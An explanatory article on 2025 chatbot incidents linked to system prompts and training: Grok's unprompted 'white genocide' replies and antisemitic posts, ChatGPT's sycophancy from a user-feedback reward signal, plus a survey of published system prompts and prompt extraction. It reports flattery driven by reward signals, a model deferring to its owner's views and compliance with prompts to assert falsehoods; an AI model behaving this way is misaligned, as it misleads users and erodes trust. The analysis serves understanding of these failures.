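In 2025, two widely used chatbots malfunctioned in public, and their system prompts were a suspected cause. Elon Musk's company xAI blamed instructions in Grok's prompt for two separate incidents. ChatGPT became excessively flattering after an update, and OpenAI edited its prompt as a stopgap before restoring the earlier model. Unlike the experiments described so far, these incidents involved real operators and millions of users, but nobody held the other conditions constant.

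### Grok on South Africa, May 2025

People on X, Musk's social network, can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply. On 14 May 2025, many of these replies brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever the question. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, and Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers. In an example from Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, Grok answered a question about a pitcher's salary by discussing the same claims and an anti-apartheid song.

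xAI explained late the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI didn't quote the instruction, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it didn't reveal what had happened to the staff involved.

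The remarks stopped within a few hours, and many of the replies were deleted. xAI said when the prompt was changed but not when the change was removed, so it is unknown how long the remarks continued after the removal. The delay could have been very short, because the software sends the prompt again with every request.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists an earlier unauthorised edit that led Grok to censor political content. After the May incident, xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and, as IT-Online reported, to publish its system prompts on GitHub.

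### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed Grok's published prompt. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that the new version told the bot not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, as long as they were well substantiated. A few days later, Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

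On 12 July, xAI said the cause was a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which had brought back a set of old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the explanation. Simon Willison, a programmer who tracks system prompts on his blog, had at first guessed that the new lines in the prompt were the cause.

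One of these lines told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, told it to understand a post's tone and context. xAI said the update made the bot susceptible to the posts it read, including extremist ones. The lines didn't mention Jews or Hitler, so if xAI is right, Grok picked up that content from other users, whereas the May instruction had supplied the topic itself.

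The old instructions were live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July. xAI paused Grok's public replies around then, so outsiders couldn't see how it behaved just after the instructions were removed. xAI had also posted that it was now blocking hate speech before Grok's replies appeared, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

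On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later, in a post quoted by Maginative, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the foundation model level. xAI's statement that day had described the faulty update as independent of the underlying language model.

### ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025

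OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version praised almost anything. In Willison's favourite example, it called a user's proposal to sell excrement on a stick "genius". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI blamed the training. The last stage favours answers that score well on reward signals such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

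A simple example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is

reward = w × main signal + (1 − w) × user feedback

| Weight of the main signal (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

With the lower weight, training favours flattery, although both signals still give each answer the same score as before. OpenAI believes the update weakened its main signal in a similar way. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company thinks the changes may have combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI called this an early assessment.

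OpenAI did not catch the problem before release. Results from the automated tests were good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. But none of the required tests measured flattery, and the company released the update.

Late on Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not publish either prompt, but a hacker extracted both. Willison (2025) shows in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* that OpenAI replaced an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and try to match their "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

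OpenAI confirmed that the "vibe" line was not the cause. It had looked like the cause, especially since an OpenAI employee had written that the company launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Other observers said the line had been in the prompt for much longer.

### How strong the evidence is

| Incident | Cause given by the company | Duration | Other changes at about the same time |
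| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok, May | An unauthorised instruction | A few hours | None reported |
| Grok, July | Old instructions restored by a software update | 16 hours | New lines in the published prompt, a block on hate speech, a pause in public replies |
| ChatGPT, April | Several training changes in combination | About five days | An emergency edit to the system prompt |

The May incident is the best evidence that a prompt can change a deployed model's behaviour. One political subject suddenly appeared in answers about baseball and vanished within hours. Hostile users could not easily have caused this, because many of the people asking had shown no interest in the subject. Retraining is also an implausible cause, because xAI would have had to retrain the model twice in a few hours. But only xAI knows what the instruction said and who wrote it. Reporters collected only the strange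 replies, so nobody outside xAI knows what share of answers went wrong.

The evidence from July is weaker because too much changed at once. The old instructions may have triggered the posts, but the lines added that weekend and users trying to provoke the bot could also have contributed. xAI named the lines it held responsible but released no results that others could check. In an update to his post, Willison quotes another programmer, Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt alone could explain the posts, since a small change to the system prompt does not push other companies' models into Nazism. If he is right, xAI's explanation and Musk's are compatible, because the instructions could have triggered behaviour that the model's training had made easy to trigger.

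The New York Times came closer to an experiment by testing Grok's answers to political questions as xAI changed the prompt. The Decoder reports that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. Grok's answers still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. These results support the view that short instructions changed Grok's political answers, but unevenly. They have little bearing on the antisemitic posts.

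In ChatGPT's case, the main evidence that the new weights caused the flattery is that it appeared when OpenAI released them. A line that had been in the prompt for much longer can't explain a sudden change by itself, although the new model may have responded to it more strongly than the old one did. OpenAI has published no measurements from the hours between the prompt edit and the rollback, so it is impossible to tell how much of the flattery the edit removed. OpenAI also did not show which training change was responsible.

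### Why OpenAI didn't rely on its edit

xAI could end both of its incidents by deleting text, if its account is right, because added text had started them. OpenAI had no such line to delete. Its edit had to work against a habit in the weights, in every reply, and system prompts tend to lose some of their hold as a conversation grows. OpenAI described the edit only as a way to "mitigate much of" the harm. It also had an earlier version of the model that it trusted and could restore in a day. Musk apparently had no such version of Grok to return to, since he pinned his hopes on the next foundation model.

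An instruction to bring up South Africa is also easier to follow than one to avoid flattery, which requires distinguishing flattery from deserved praise. The update had probably made ChatGPT worse at this. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery, but Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from those the company wanted. Repeating the instruction in the system prompt was therefore unlikely to fix the problem completely.

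Grok's instructions had a wide effect partly because the same prompt preceded every reply the bot posted, so one bad line could affect thousands of conversations. This reach came from how the product used the prompt, and it doesn't show that the line was unusually powerful.

Companies use prompts to correct habits that a model shows without instruction. In July 2025, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question, though its published prompt contained no instruction to do so. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and so looked for those of its maker. The company added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis", and The Decoder reports that, according to xAI, the searches stopped.

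In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share one underlying model, responded worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm and had room for improvement on child safety. It reports that updates to the system prompt it uses on its website "largely dealt with" these problems. Developers who connect their own software to the model through Anthropic's API don't get that prompt and would need to write similar instructions.

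Training also affects how readily a model follows a bad instruction. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 complied more often than its other recent models with system prompts to assert claims that contradicted the model's own knowledge. The same bad instruction could therefore do more damage in one model than in another, which is close to Bicking's point about Grok.

### What published system prompts contain in 2026

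Anthropic publishes the longest public record of a chatbot's system prompts, going back to 2024. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian edition of its documentation that leaves the prompt in English, includes a version dated 9 November 2026. It runs to more than 3,000 words and gives Claude no expert role. These are its main parts:

| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Facts about products | Names of current models, and where to send questions about billing |
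| Refusals | No help with weapons or malicious code, whatever reason the user gives |
| Medicine for children | Ask for age and weight, and never give a dose from memory |
| Tone and format | No more than one question per reply, and no use of the word "genuinely" |
| Wellbeing | Don't reinforce beliefs that suggest psychosis |
| Politics | The same effort and tone for every party |
| Knowledge cutoff | Reliable knowledge ends in May 2026 |

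Some of this is information the model could not have learned in training. For example, the prompt has a slot for the current date and time, and it records that Anthropic suspended access to two models on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July. It also describes a reminder that Anthropic may attach to a user's message to help Claude keep following its instructions in a long conversation, so the company evidently expects some drift.

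Claude's system prompt changes in response to news as well as to new models. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found a long new section on copyright in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. The section appeared within days of reports that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over lyrics, and Willison doubts the timing was a coincidence.

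xAI's collection covers the Grok assistant, the bot on X and some smaller features. Its first published prompts told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical", according to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. The files are less useful as a guide to the current product. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a summary of the project's activity, showed in May 2026 that xAI had not changed them for about six months. They may no longer match the prompts that Grok receives.

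Other companies published less. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no transparency about the system prompts of leading models at OpenAI, Google, Meta or three Chinese developers. OpenAI does publish the instructions for Codex, its coding agent. In April 2026, as Willison noted, those instructions told GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins, gremlins or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. This seems intended to correct a habit the model had picked up in training.

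### What outsiders can check

Dated copies of a system prompt let anyone see when a company added or dropped a rule. Willison keeps every version of Claude's prompt in a form that highlights the differences. A researcher can also give a published prompt to the same model through an API, remove one line at a time and measure the effect. No such test was published with either the xAI or the OpenAI incident.

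Testing can sometimes confirm that a published line is in use. The Fable 5.1 prompt includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison made the same request and got the axolotl.

Confirming that no other instructions are in use is much harder. The July incident is the clearest example. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that the line xAI blamed appeared nowhere in the history of its published prompts, and he urged xAI to publish new prompts automatically because its manual process had failed. Anyone who relied on the public files would have investigated the wrong instructions, as Willison first did.

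Anthropic's public record also has gaps. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, the model described detailed rules that were missing from the public text and attributed them to a separate block of instructions. A model's description of its own prompt can be wrong, but this one fits Anthropic's note.

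Regulators may see more than the public does, because the European Union's code of practice for AI asks companies that sign it to include the system prompt in a report on each model. The report should also include the principles the model should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions. But even a complete prompt would not have revealed the cause of ChatGPT's flattery, which OpenAI traced to the reward signals used in training.
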